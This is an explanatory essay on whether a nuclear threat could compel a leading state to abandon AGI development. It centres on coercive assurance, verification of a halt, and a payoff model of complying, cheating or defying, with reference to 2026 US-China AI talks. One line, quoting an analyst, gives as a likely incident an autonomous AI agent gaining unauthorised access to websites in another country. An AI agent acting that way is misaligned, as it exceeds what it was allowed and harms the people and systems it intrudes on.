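# The assurance problem in threatening a rival to make it abandon AGI development

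## What a threat to stop AGI development demands and promises

A state coerces another when it uses a conditional threat to change what the other does. The state that makes the threat is the coercer, and the state that receives it is the target. Governments coerce each other over borders, trade and weapons programmes, usually by threatening sanctions or military force. They might one day do the same over artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, which makes it harder to write a clear demand. In the extreme case, a nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind in AI threatens the leading state with nuclear attack unless it stops building AGI.

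That version is hypothetical. In 2026, Washington and Beijing announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI accidents, neither of which is an ultimatum. A government could have reason to refuse even a nuclear threat, because the leader gains by giving in only if that ends the danger. The leader has to believe that complying would prevent an attack, and it has to be able to show that it has stopped developing AGI.

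### The promise inside a threat

Strategists divide coercion into deterrence, which means getting a rival not to start something ("do not invade"), and compellence, which means getting it to change what it is already doing ("withdraw your troops"). Demanding that a rival abandon AGI is compellence, because companies are already working on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. Compellence is harder because the target has to reverse course where others can see it, whereas a state that gives in to deterrence can claim it never meant to act.

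In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) finds three components in every coercive exchange: a looming punishment, a demand, and an assurance, stated or implied, that the punishment will not follow if the target meets the demand. He calls the last of these coercive assurance. Without it, the coercer is only warning of harm to come. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "Stop or I'll shoot" has force only if the person who hears it also understands "and if you stop, I won't". In a passage Pauly quotes, Schelling writes that the pain has to appear "contingent on his behavior", since a target who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

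Governments sometimes forget to pair a threat with an assurance. When a senior Bush administration official was asked during the 2003 invasion of Iraq what Iran should learn from the war, he replied, "Take a number." Pauly cites the remark as an example of a threat without assurance, because the official didn't say how Iran could avoid an attack.

In coercive assurance, a state threatens harm and asks the target to believe that the harm depends on what the target does next. This is easy to confuse with friendlier promises. A state that pledges to defend an ally is offering protection, and one that signs a non-aggression pact is telling a non-ally that it means no harm. Coercive assurance also differs from an inducement. Trade concessions that the lagging state offered the leader in return for a halt would be an inducement, whereas leaving the leader's cities standing only means that the threat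 isn't carried out.

The usual diagram of coercion leaves out a decision the coercer makes after the target concedes. There, the coercer threatens, the target defies or concedes, and concession brings peace. Pauly adds a step after concession in which the coercer chooses again whether to punish. Peace therefore depends on that later choice, which the target has to predict before it gives anything up.

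### How often threats work

Compellent threats do not work very often. In the earlier scholarship Pauly cites, threats by the United States worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. Stronger coercers in general achieved their compellent aims 36 percent of the time.

Each figure is the share of past threats that succeeded, and scholars have to judge which ones did. Under Pauly's definition, a threat succeeds if it causes the target to change its behaviour as the coercer demanded, so a scholar must decide what the target would have done without the threat. Pauly's theory also treats a partial concession as a success, which a stricter scholar might not. These counts are unlikely to include governments that quietly drop a plan because they can guess how a stronger neighbour would react, so the rates may understate what power can achieve. The rates are a poor guide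 to whether a nuclear threat over AGI would succeed, because both the penalty and the demand would be far out of the ordinary.

What the numbers do establish is that strength alone does not bring compliance. Pauly sets out four explanations for why threats fail, and all of them could apply to AGI:

- The target may think the coercer is bluffing, a reasonable suspicion if the target has nuclear weapons of its own and could strike back.
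- It may find the demand too large to meet at any price. Regime change is the standard example, and a government that sees AGI as the basis of its future security might put abandoning it in the same class.
- It may fear that conceding will leave it weaker when the next demand arrives. Czechoslovakia gave up its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938.
- It may expect to suffer the punishment whatever it does.

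Scholars and officials have spent most of their effort on the bluffing problem. Pauly counted threats and coercive assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents issued since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He thinks this neglect of assurances is harmful, partly because steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. The low success rates cannot confirm that diagnosis, since any of the four explanations would produce them. His evidence comes from the histories of the nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

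### Why a lagging nuclear power might try it anyway

A state would need a very strong reason to risk nuclear war over a computing project. The obvious one is fear that a rival will gain a permanent lead. Technological leads usually erode, but if AGI can do scientific research, it can do research on AI, and a modest lead might grow instead. The leader might learn to track submarines, disable command networks or intercept missiles well enough that the other side's arsenal was no longer a deterrent. A government that believed this would expect its nuclear weapons to give it more leverage today than in five years. A state might also fear that the leader, whatever its intentions, will build a system it cannot control, which would endanger the laggard too.

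In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states already have the incentive and the means, including cyberattacks, to threaten AI projects they find destabilising. They note that some analysts have called for seizing a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Rival governments can read those calls. The paper is about deterrence by sabotage, which is much milder than a nuclear strike, and they say they are describing a dynamic, not advocating attacks.

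How much a lagging state should fear its rival's lead depends on whether the lead would last, which nobody knows, and on what the laggard believes about its own chances. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the US–China summit of September 2026 that the United States was ahead in AI but that China remained close enough to believe it could catch up, as VOA reported. A state that believes it can catch up can keep racing, which is less dangerous than threatening nuclear war. The threat starts to look attractive only if a government concludes that it has lost the race before the winner has finished. The period when a threat looks attractive could be short, might never come, or might begin without anyone noticing.

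### What the leader would have to stop

A demand to stop developing AGI covers several things, and a state could give up some of them while keeping the rest.

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train or run AI. They often measure a job in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A leading AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them running at full speed for a hundred days would perform a little under 10^26. Developers can use chips that they don't own, even chips in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

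Training produces a model. The computer runs data through the model, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. Training a frontier system occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is why people who want to limit AI tend to look at training first.

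Running a trained model is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, though a popular service produces a great many answers. Inference makes a demand harder to draft because it can also advance AI development. Developers use existing models to write code and carry out experiments for the next ones.

A trained model consists of weights, which are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

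A leader that cancels its next big training run but keeps serving its existing models to hospitals and software firms has stopped some of its work, but whether it has stopped enough depends on the demand. The coercer's promise is equally vague, because "we will not attack if you stop" can be no clearer than the word "stop". This vagueness would give a coercer that wanted to strike anyway an excuse, and even an honest one might convince itself that the leader had cheated.

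### A promise on one side, proof on the other

A threat to stop AGI development requires the coercer to make a promise about its own future conduct. It also requires the target to prove that it is complying, and to keep proving it for as long as the halt lasts.

A threat can fail because the coercer cannot verify the halt or because the leader does not trust the coercer's promise, even if the other problem is solved. Suppose inspectors could see every chip in the leader's territory and certify that all frontier work had ended. The certification would be of little use to the leader if it expected the coercer to attack anyway or to return in a year with a new demand. Or suppose the coercer sincerely wants only the halt, but the leader has no way to show that it has halted. The coercer would like to keep its word but cannot tell whether the leader has met the condition.

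The second failure also makes the first worse. A leader that has stopped but cannot prove it risks a false alarm, in which the coercer suspects it of cheating even though it has complied. Even a sincere coercer might then attack by mistake. That risk counts against complying just as the coercer's bad faith would. The coercer cannot remove it by declaring good intentions, but better proof of compliance can reduce it. Verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to a limit, therefore affects whether the leader can rely on the coercer's promise, as well as whether the coercer can confirm that the leader has stopped.

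Both the demand and the promise become harder to uphold over time. Others can see troops leave a province and can see any operation to send them back, but a research programme can shut down and reopen days later in another building. The leader would have to keep providing evidence that it had stopped, while the coercer would have to keep holding back, possibly through several changes of government.

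### Where diplomacy stood in November 2026

The diplomacy of 2026 barely addressed either half. That September, the United States and China included AI in their trade consultations for the first time, in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments published nearly identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. Both said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" throughout because President Trump prefers that name for AI in general, not because the talks are about systems beyond human ability.

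An incident channel carries news of accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using it would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. He said each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Even then, each government would learn only what the other chose to pass on. On 10 November Bessent described plans for the next exchange, including best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*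 (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*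 reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the formal dialogue was to resume on the 27th, after the summit announcements, so those announcements don't show what that round produced. Before it, the two governments had announced no limit on frontier AI development, so inspectors would have had no such limit to verify. The governments had described one restriction, on military decisions, but had published no way to check compliance with it. The planned exchange on testing comes closest to verification, because engineers who compare methods learn something about what the other side can measure, but it would not give either government access to the other's data centres.

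## The target's choice between complying, defying and cheating

A government that receives an ultimatum over AGI can comply and stop the work, defy the ultimatum openly, or announce that it has stopped and carry on in secret. A small model shows when complying is the target's best choice. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how any real government would behave.

### Two conditions for compliance

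Let C be the cost of the punishment to the target and V the value of continuing openly. Secret work has to be smaller and slower, so it brings the target only a fraction of V, written aV, where a lies between 0 and 1. Stopping is worth zero before any punishment. The chance of punishment is p after open defiance, d after secret continuation and q after real compliance. Even q is above zero, because a coercer might attack in bad faith or after a false alarm. The target's expected payoffs are:

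- Open defiance: V − pC
- Cheating: aV − dC
- Compliance: −qC

Compliance beats open defiance when −qC is greater than V − pC. Moving the terms around gives the defiance condition:

(p − q)C > V

Compliance beats cheating when −qC is greater than aV − dC, which gives the cheating condition:

(d − q)C > aV

The target complies only if both inequalities hold. The left side of each is the difference between two probabilities of punishment, multiplied by the harm the punishment would do. The threat's force therefore depends on how much complying reduces the target's risk of punishment, which may be very little if the risk is high whatever the target does.

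In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) write that a rational target asks how likely the coercer is to carry out its threat if the target resists, and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. These questions correspond roughly to p and q, if a fresh round of demands counts as punishment. Cebul and colleagues trace a form of the assurance dilemma to the coercer's power. As a coercer grows stronger, p and q both rise, so the gap between them may or may not widen. Their account has no equivalent of d, because their target either resists or complies, but d may well decide the target's choice over AGI.

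Suppose C is 100, V is 15 and a is 0.8, so that secret work is worth 12. Set p at 0.30, d at 0.20 and q at 0.05. Open defiance is then worth 15 − 30 = −15, cheating is worth 12 − 20 = −8, and compliance is worth −5, so compliance is the least bad option. The table shows the effect of changing one probability at a time.

| Case | Defy openly | Cheat | Comply | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −15 | −8 | −5 | Comply |
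| q rises to 0.20 | −15 | −8 | −20 | Cheat |
| d falls to 0.10 | −15 | +2 | −5 | Cheat |

When q rises to 0.20, an honest target is in as much danger as a cheating one and has also given up its programme. Compliance becomes the worst of the three options, even though the threat against open defiance is as strong as before. When d falls to 0.10 instead, cheating becomes safe enough to be better than complying, even though the coercer's promise is as reliable as it was at the start. A coercer could cause the first failure by being untrustworthy and the second by being poorly informed.

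Compliance is only narrowly the target's best choice in the starting case. If only q changes, compliance remains best while q is below 0.08. If only d changes, it remains best while d is above 0.17. But the coercer can also try to lower a. If d is only 0.10, the cheating condition becomes 5 > 15a, so compliance is still best if secret work is worth less than a third of open work. Inspectors who can't reliably find a covert project might still force it to stay so small that it isn't worth the risk.

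### When a heavier punishment helps

If d equals q, the left side of the cheating condition is zero however large C is. The target faces the same danger whether it cheats or complies, but cheating leaves it with aV. Threatening to destroy ten cities instead of one therefore gives it no more reason to comply rather than cheat.

If d is even slightly larger than q, the severity of the punishment, C, starts to matter. The cheating condition then requires C to exceed aV divided by the gap, d − q. With aV at 12, C must exceed 80 if the gap is 0.15, 240 if it is 0.05, and 1,200 if it is 0.01. Nuclear war might well harm a country more than a hundred times as much as a covert AI project could benefit it, so in theory a one-percentage-point difference in risk could be enough to deter cheating.

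Even quite a weak assurance can be enough to make the target comply. Suppose the target expects a 50 percent chance of attack if it complies, 70 percent if it cheats and 90 percent if it defies openly. With the original C and V, compliance yields −50, cheating −58 and open defiance −75, so the target complies. Pauly likewise argues that assurances need not be perfectly credible, and that targets accept a higher risk of being punished despite complying when the threatened punishment is more severe.

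This analysis treats C and d as independent, which they probably aren't. To punish a cheat, the coercer must find evidence of cheating and then decide to act on it. A government might impose sanctions because it strongly suspects a secret data centre, but few would start a nuclear war on ambiguous evidence. As the threatened punishment grows, the coercer will want better proof before it acts, and a target that knows this will lower its estimate of d.

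Suppose the coercer raises the punishment C from 100 to 1,000 but would now act only on near-certain evidence, so that d drops from 0.20 to 0.03. This caution also protects honest targets, so q drops from 0.05 to 0.02. The gap between d and q is now 0.01, and 0.01 × 1,000 is 10, which is less than the 12 the target gains from secret work. The heavier threat therefore fails, although the lighter one would have secured compliance, since 0.15 × 100 is 15. If q had dropped to 0.01 instead, the product would be 20 and the heavier threat would have worked. Whether a nuclear threat is stronger than a conventional one therefore depends on how fast the gap between d and q closes as the punishment grows.

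### What a clean report is worth

The coercer has to judge whether the target is cheating, usually from imperfect reports. Suppose it initially puts the chance of cheating at 30 percent. Its inspectors and intelligence services detect cheating 60 percent of the time when it is happening, and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is not. They report finding no cheating.

Of 1,000 targets in this position, 300 would be cheating, and the inspectors would miss 40 percent of them, or 120. Of the 700 honest targets, 630 would get a clean report. Cheats would therefore receive 120 of the 750 clean reports, or 16 percent, so a clean report roughly halves the coercer's estimate of the chance that the target is cheating, from 30 percent to 16 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on what the coercer thinks it would lose if the target secretly reached AGI, and a government that expects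 to lose everything may not be reassured.

A second clean report would lower the figure to about 8 percent, but only if the two inspections could fail independently. If the first team missed a covert project because nobody knew which building to visit, the second team will probably miss it too. More reports of the same kind can then leave the figure close to where it was after the first.

An alarm is not conclusive either. The inspectors would catch 180 of the 300 cheats and wrongly accuse 70 of the 700 honest targets. If a coercer attacked on every alarm, 28 percent of its attacks would hit an innocent state. A government might tighten an embargo on such evidence but hesitate to launch missiles.

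These detection rates can also be used to calculate how likely the coercer must be to act on an alarm in order to deter cheating. Suppose the coercer acts in good faith and punishes only after an alarm, with probability s. A cheating target then faces punishment with probability 0.6s and an honest one with probability 0.1s, so the gap between d and q is 0.5s. If C is 100 and secret work is worth 12, s must exceed 24 percent. If C is 1,000, s must exceed only 2.4 percent. Raising the punishment tenfold therefore strengthens the threat against cheating unless it cuts s by a factor of ten or more.

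If inspectors raised alarms against honest targets as often as against cheats, the gap would be zero for any value of s, and a clean report would leave the coercer's suspicion at 30 percent.

### Mistaken wars over hidden build-ups

The 30 percent starting suspicion was arbitrary. In practice a coercer would base its suspicion on how tempting cheating is for the target, which depends partly on how the coercer is likely to respond. Game theorists handle this by solving for both sides' behaviour together.

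*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that can invest in military power and a rival that can attack before the investment pays off. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters any large and rapid build-up. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to complete it and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

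The online appendix gives the formulas for the case in which neither peace nor war is certain. The rival always attacks when it detects an investment. When it detects nothing, it estimates the chance of a hidden investment, much as in the inspection example but without false alarms, and sometimes attacks anyway. Debs and Monteiro show that better detection lowers both the probability of war and the share of wars that are mistaken attacks on a state that had built nothing.

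As an invented example, suppose a build-up lowers the target's payoff by 2, a successful one shifts 10 from the rival to the target, and a war destroys 3. If the rival detects a build-up 60 percent of the time, their formulas give war 66 percent of the time, and 37 percent of those wars are mistaken. At a detection rate of 75 percent, war happens 58 percent of the time and 13 percent of wars are mistaken. Above 80 percent, the target no longer finds it worthwhile to build, and there is no war. Oddly, the target builds more often at 75 percent than at 60, because a rival that sees nothing is less inclined to attack. These percentages assume two perfectly calculating players, so they deserve little weight as forecasts. The more useful result is that an honest state can be attacked even without a false alarm, because its rival knows it might be hiding a build-up.

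In the 60 percent case, the target faces an attack 80 percent of the time if it builds and 50 percent of the time if it does not. In the payoff model above, a gap that wide would make compliance easy to secure. The target in the Debs and Monteiro formulas is still willing to gamble because Debs and Monteiro assume that an attack leaves it no worse off than the peace terms its rival would otherwise have imposed. A target caught building therefore loses only what it spent on the build-up. That assumption might fit a weak state facing a dominant one, but it does not fit a nuclear attack on a leading power, which would have so much to lose that it would be easier to deter than the target in their model. The part of their argument that carries over best is that a rival that fears a permanent lead has a reason to act before it has proof.

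### When silence raises suspicion

A clean report calmed the coercer in the inspection example, but *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) describes a situation in which hearing nothing alarms the coercer.

A state is developing nuclear weapons in two stages, and a second state occasionally gets a signal of which stage the programme has reached. Without an agreement, the first state invests at every opportunity, because a failed attempt doesn't change how the second state behaves and a successful one permanently improves the first state's bargaining position. The second state knows this, so it sees each period without a signal as another in which the programme may have entered its final stage.

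Bas and Coe give a formula for how suspicion grows. Suppose that each period the programme has a 10 percent chance of entering the final stage and, once there, a 20 percent chance of producing a weapon. After one period without a signal, the watcher puts the chance that the programme is in its final stage at 8 percent. This estimate rises to 26 percent after five periods and 36 percent after ten. It then levels off at about 44 percent, because a programme that had been in its final stage for long would probably have produced a weapon by now, and Bas and Coe assume that everyone would know at once. If the programme were at least as likely to enter the final stage as to finish it, the estimate would climb towards certainty. A signal that the programme is still in its first stage resets the estimate to zero. Without such a signal, the watcher may eventually prefer attacking to waiting.

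Silence has this effect because the watcher already assumes that the other state is working on a bomb and wonders only how far it has got, so a quiet period does not suggest that work has stopped. The clean report in the earlier example was evidence because inspectors were more likely to give one to an honest state than to a cheat. A leader that halted AGI development and then merely went quiet would not reassure a rival convinced that it was still working. To benefit from its restraint, it would have to give the rival evidence that would be hard to produce while running a covert project.

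The assumption that everyone learns of a success at once may also fail for AGI. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but a laboratory could have a far more capable model for months before outsiders found out. Seeing no breakthrough would then not reassure the watcher that the project was still some way off, so its suspicion would be less likely to level off.

Much of what happens in this model depends on chance, which affects how early the programme advances and whether the watcher finds out in time. Bas and Coe say the results include surprise proliferation, crises over suspected progress and possibly mistaken preventive wars. They find that the progress of real nuclear programmes and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most such confrontations. They also conclude that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. The Debs and Monteiro example makes this less surprising, though the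 mechanism may differ.

An agreement can also fail because a state expects a better deal later, as in the earlier version of the model in Coe (2012), *Economic Origins of War and Peace*. A state may invest partly to get more in return for giving up. The payoff model holds V fixed, but a leader in AI might reasonably expect a more advanced project to bring larger concessions, and hold out until it had one.

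### Bargaining over the terms

So far the target could only comply or defy. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) starts with two simple games that offer only these choices. In the Cuban missile crisis, war would have been so damaging to the United States that the Soviet Union could expect no attack whether or not it removed its missiles. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, war looked attractive enough to the United States that Saddam Hussein could expect an attack even if he cooperated with inspectors. In the payoff model, p and q are both 0 in the Cuban example and both 1 in the Iraqi one, so the gap between them is zero and the threat fails in both cases.

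Those games are deliberately simple, and the Soviet Union did in fact remove its missiles. Debs goes on to argue that once states can negotiate, a promise nobody believes does not by itself convincingly explain war. In his two-period model, the weaker side expects that showing weakness now will lead the stronger side to demand more later, so it asks for better terms at the start, and the two can still settle. War happens instead because the stronger side hopes to crush its opponent in the first battle and avoid making concessions afterwards. Scholars disagree on this. Debs notes that in a model by Fearon and Jin (2021), promises nobody believes do cause war when the uncertainty is about capabilities, though not when it is about resolve. A coercer worried about a hidden AGI project would be uncertain mainly about capabilities.

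A lagging state might try to rescue a deal by offering the leader something valuable for stopping. A payment made in advance would help against open defiance but not against cheating, because a cheat would collect it too. A payment that depends on a clean report would favour honesty only if honest targets get clean reports more often than cheats do. With the detection rates used earlier, an honest target collects it 90 percent of the time and a cheat 40 percent of the time, so half of the payment's value counts in favour of complying. Since secret work is worth 12, a coercer that would never strike could still make honesty the better choice by offering more than 24.

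A coercer could also try to make its promise more believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it. In Kydd and McManus's (2015) model of coercive assurances, as Cebul and colleagues summarise it, leaders are penalised at home if they break a public promise of restraint. A leader who has made such a promise gains less by fighting and will settle for a smaller share of whatever is in dispute, which can help resolve the crisis. For a target deciding whether to stop work on AGI, such a promise would mean a lower q.

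The result depends on leaders actually losing support at home if they break a promise not to attack. Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for signs that leaders suffered politically for failing to carry out public threats, and found hardly any. Their evidence concerns threats, and voters may feel differently about a leader who promised peace and then went to war. Levy and others (2015), cited by Cebul and colleagues, found that leaders do suffer a penalty for entering conflicts after promising to stay out. Even so, a president who attacked would presumably tell voters that the other side had cheated, and if inspectors could not show otherwise, many voters might believe it. The penalty would also do little to restrain a government that does not answer to its public.

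## Why a target may expect punishment even if it complies

In the payoff model, q is the chance that a target suffers the punishment even if it complies. A government deciding whether to stop work on AGI would have to estimate q for its particular coercer, and Pauly gives four reasons why the estimate might be high. The coercer may be insincere. It may have tied several demands to the same punishment. Somebody else may be able to punish the target whatever the coercer promises. Or complying may reveal something that makes the coercer want to attack after all. Pauly built the theory on disputes over nuclear weapons programmes, so applying it to AGI is an inference.

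Even a threat that has already done damage can fail if the target doesn't believe that complying will end the harm. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used a virus called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. A week later, only about 300 had paid. Pauly attributes this to the hackers' failure to show that they would restore the files of those who paid, and they did make little effort to do so. Some victims presumably had other reasons not to pay, such as having backups or not needing the files.

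### When the coercer is insincere

A government that has already decided on war may still make demands, to hide its preparations or to make its attack look like a last resort. Japan hid its preparations in 1941 by continuing to negotiate with the United States after deciding to fight. After 11 September 2001, President Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, later explaining that exposing their defiance would "firm up our justification for a military strike". A coercer may also want to hurt a target that has given in, to weaken an enemy further or to frighten others. When Cambodia seized an American ship, the Mayaguez, in 1975, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after it had released the crew.

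These motives would be weaker against an AI leader with nuclear weapons, because it could retaliate. A lagging state that wanted to attack by surprise would also be unwise to announce its threat. But if the leader's data centres were helping to defend networks or design weapons, the lagging state might still prefer to fight after the leader had shut them down, and the leader could not easily rule this out.

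Pauly's remedies for the other three problems help a little with this one, because they require the coercer to give something up, and a coercer that plans to attack anyway has little reason to do that.

### Several demands behind one threat

Coercers usually want more than one thing from a rival. If the same sanctions punish a state for its nuclear programme and for its human rights record, giving up the programme may bring no relief. Pauly calls such demands entangled. Schelling noticed the same effect in his children, who defied him once they saw that he was "mad already". Pauly thinks North Korea similarly worries that after a nuclear deal, Washington would relabel its nuclear sanctions as missile or human rights sanctions and keep them.

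The coercer can remedy this by giving each demand its own punishment, so that a partial concession avoids part of the pain. Separating the demands is also some evidence that the coercer is sincere. It requires a government to decide which demands matter most and disappoint the people at home who care about the rest, and an insincere coercer is less likely to do this.

A state can separate its demands more easily with sanctions than with nuclear weapons. It can lift one tariff and keep another, but it has no obvious way to show that certain warheads are reserved for its demand about AGI. A lagging state could promise not to use nuclear threats in its other disputes with the leader, but the leader would have little evidence beyond the promise itself.

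The demand to stop AGI development can also contain several demands backed by the same threat. Suppose the coercer threatens the same attack over training new models, running existing ones and building data centres. A target that stops only the training has given up something valuable and may be in as much danger as before. A coercer that would settle for an end to training should therefore say so, and should threaten a much milder punishment for the other two activities.

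### Other states with their own weapons

In August 1757, a British garrison of 2,300 men surrendered Fort William Henry to the French general Montcalm and prepared to retreat under the agreed terms. France's Native allies, who had fought for plunder, did not accept the terms and attacked the departing column, causing dozens of casualties. In the account that Pauly follows, the French couldn't enforce their promise but hadn't planned to deceive the British.

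Pauly calls an actor a spoiler if it can punish the target and wants more than the coercer does. An actor that wants less is a partner, because a deal that satisfies the coercer will satisfy it too. Spoilers can be part of the coercer's own government. In 2017, for example, Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. Coercers often create the problem themselves. They recruit allies and stir up domestic opinion to make a threat more frightening, and then cannot restrain them.

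A coercer dealing with spoilers has to show the target that the coercer alone decides whether the punishment happens. It can exclude the spoilers by holding talks in secret, buy them off, or let the target overhear it pressing its allies to accept the terms. Pauly thinks bargains are easier to prevent than to undo, so keeping spoilers away until the deal is done may be enough.

In a dispute over AGI, the obvious spoilers are other nuclear states. The coercer might accept an end to new training runs while a third government insisted that the leader also destroy its existing models. A leader that satisfied the coercer would still face the third government's demand. If the coercer had brought in that government to strengthen its threat, it would have made its own promise not to punish compliance less useful. The coercer might do better to get the other nuclear powers to endorse the exact terms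 before the leader stops anything, though a state that feared the leader's AI enough could still refuse, or endorse the terms and change its mind.

A coercer can also lose control of its own forces. In 1940 the German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city, then tried to hold back the raid while the city negotiated its surrender. His order reached the air base late, and bombers dropped sixty tons of ordnance on a city that had just given in. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so a nuclear coercer would need to leave a long gap between its deadline and any launch.

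### What a concession gives away

A target may also fear how the coercer will react to what compliance reveals. When a state admits to a secret programme, it shows that it lied and perhaps that it got further than anyone thought. Coming clean may only convince the coercer that there is more to find, a problem the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls the cheater's dilemma. Pauly adds that a coercer can promise in good faith not to punish the target and still break that promise, because it doesn't know how it will react to what it later learns.

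His remedy is for the coercer to share what it already knows. A suspect is more willing to confess to something the police can prove they already know, because confessing does the suspect no further harm. Similarly, a coercer can show the target its evidence and make clear that the offer stands even though the evidence is true.

Existing AI companies advertise much of their work, so a leading state might keep secret how close it is to AGI rather than the fact that it is trying. Suppose the coercer believes the leader is five years away, but the leader's declaration of what it will stop reveals that it is five months away. The coercer may decide that a halt so easy to reverse is worthless. It might then attack while it still can, or demand that the leader destroy its models. A leader that foresaw this would be tempted to understate its progress, which would put it in breach of the agreement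 from the first day.

The coercer could present its own estimate of the target's progress and promise that the terms hold if the estimate is right. This would reassure a target whose true progress is close to the estimate, but not one that is much further along, which has the most to fear from telling the truth. A coercer might do better to promise in advance that if the target turns out to be further along than estimated, it will respond only by asking for more inspections, provided the target's progress is below a stated level. But the coercer might not keep that promise if it learned that its rival was months from AGI.

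### New demands after the first

Some threats become less useful and harder to carry out once the target gives in. In 2016 President Erdoğan threatened to send Syrian refugees on to Europe unless the European Union paid to support them in Turkey. Once the money was paying to house them there, he had less reason and less ability to carry out the threat. To describe such cases, Pauly borrows the political scientist Kenneth Oye's distinction between extortionists, who create a link between two issues to get their way, and explainers, who point to a link that already exists: "If you do X, I'll have no need to do Y."

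A lagging state whose only concern was AGI could claim to be an explainer. It would not want to destroy the leader's cities, and once it was sure the danger had passed, it would not need to. This is probably the best argument for believing its promise not to punish a leader that complies. The promise would also be simple to keep, because the coercer would only have to refrain from acting. A state that coerces with sanctions, by contrast, may have to do a good deal to remove them, as Pauly (2025) points out in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*.

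Even if the target abandoned AGI development, the coercer would still have its missiles and would have learned that the threat works. It could next demand that the target close its chip factories or abandon an ally. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and on 28 August the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions. President Roosevelt responded on 3 September with two more conditions. In late November, when Japan again seemed ready to comply, the United States added ten more. Pauly, drawing on Dale Copeland's work, argues that Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. However, Japan was preparing for war throughout these talks, so the case also gives coercers a reason to distrust their targets.

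A nuclear ultimatum could also damage the existing promise of deterrence that each side is safe as long as it does not attack. Pauly argues that pressing North Korea to give up its weapons undermines this promise, because Pyongyang learns that it may suffer even if it never uses them. A leader threatened with nuclear attack over research inside their own country would have the same reason to doubt that peaceful behaviour keeps it safe.

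*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) instead explains resistance by the target's concern for its reputation. States usually make compellent threats against much weaker adversaries, and these threats often fail. In Sechser's model, a target that appeases an aggressor gains a reputation for yielding, so it may refuse a demand it could otherwise accept in the hope of deterring the next one. Challengers can compensate the target with side payments or smaller demands, but *Goliath's Curse* also argues that military strength creates information problems, so a strong challenger may not recognize how much compensation its target needs.

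Cebul and colleagues agree that targets fear future demands but doubt that they resist in order to prevent those demands. They think a target resists because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, and so prefers to keep what it has for as long as it can. Similarly, Pauly argues that a reputation for toughness is of little use to a state that expects to lose today what the reputation was meant to protect. He also thinks that bribes don't address the problem, because they leave the target as suspicious as before.

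The difference would matter to a coercer deciding what to offer. If the leader in AI worried mainly about looking weak, money or a secret settlement might persuade it to stop. Neither would help much if it expected to be attacked even after stopping. The leader could easily have both worries. Giving up AGI might also leave it materially weaker when the next demand came, even if no one doubted its resolve.

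### An experiment on power and restraint

It is hard to tell from past disputes whether a target gave in because it believed the threat or because it believed the promise not to punish it if it complied. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tried to separate the two in an online survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Experts in the story take this to mean provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

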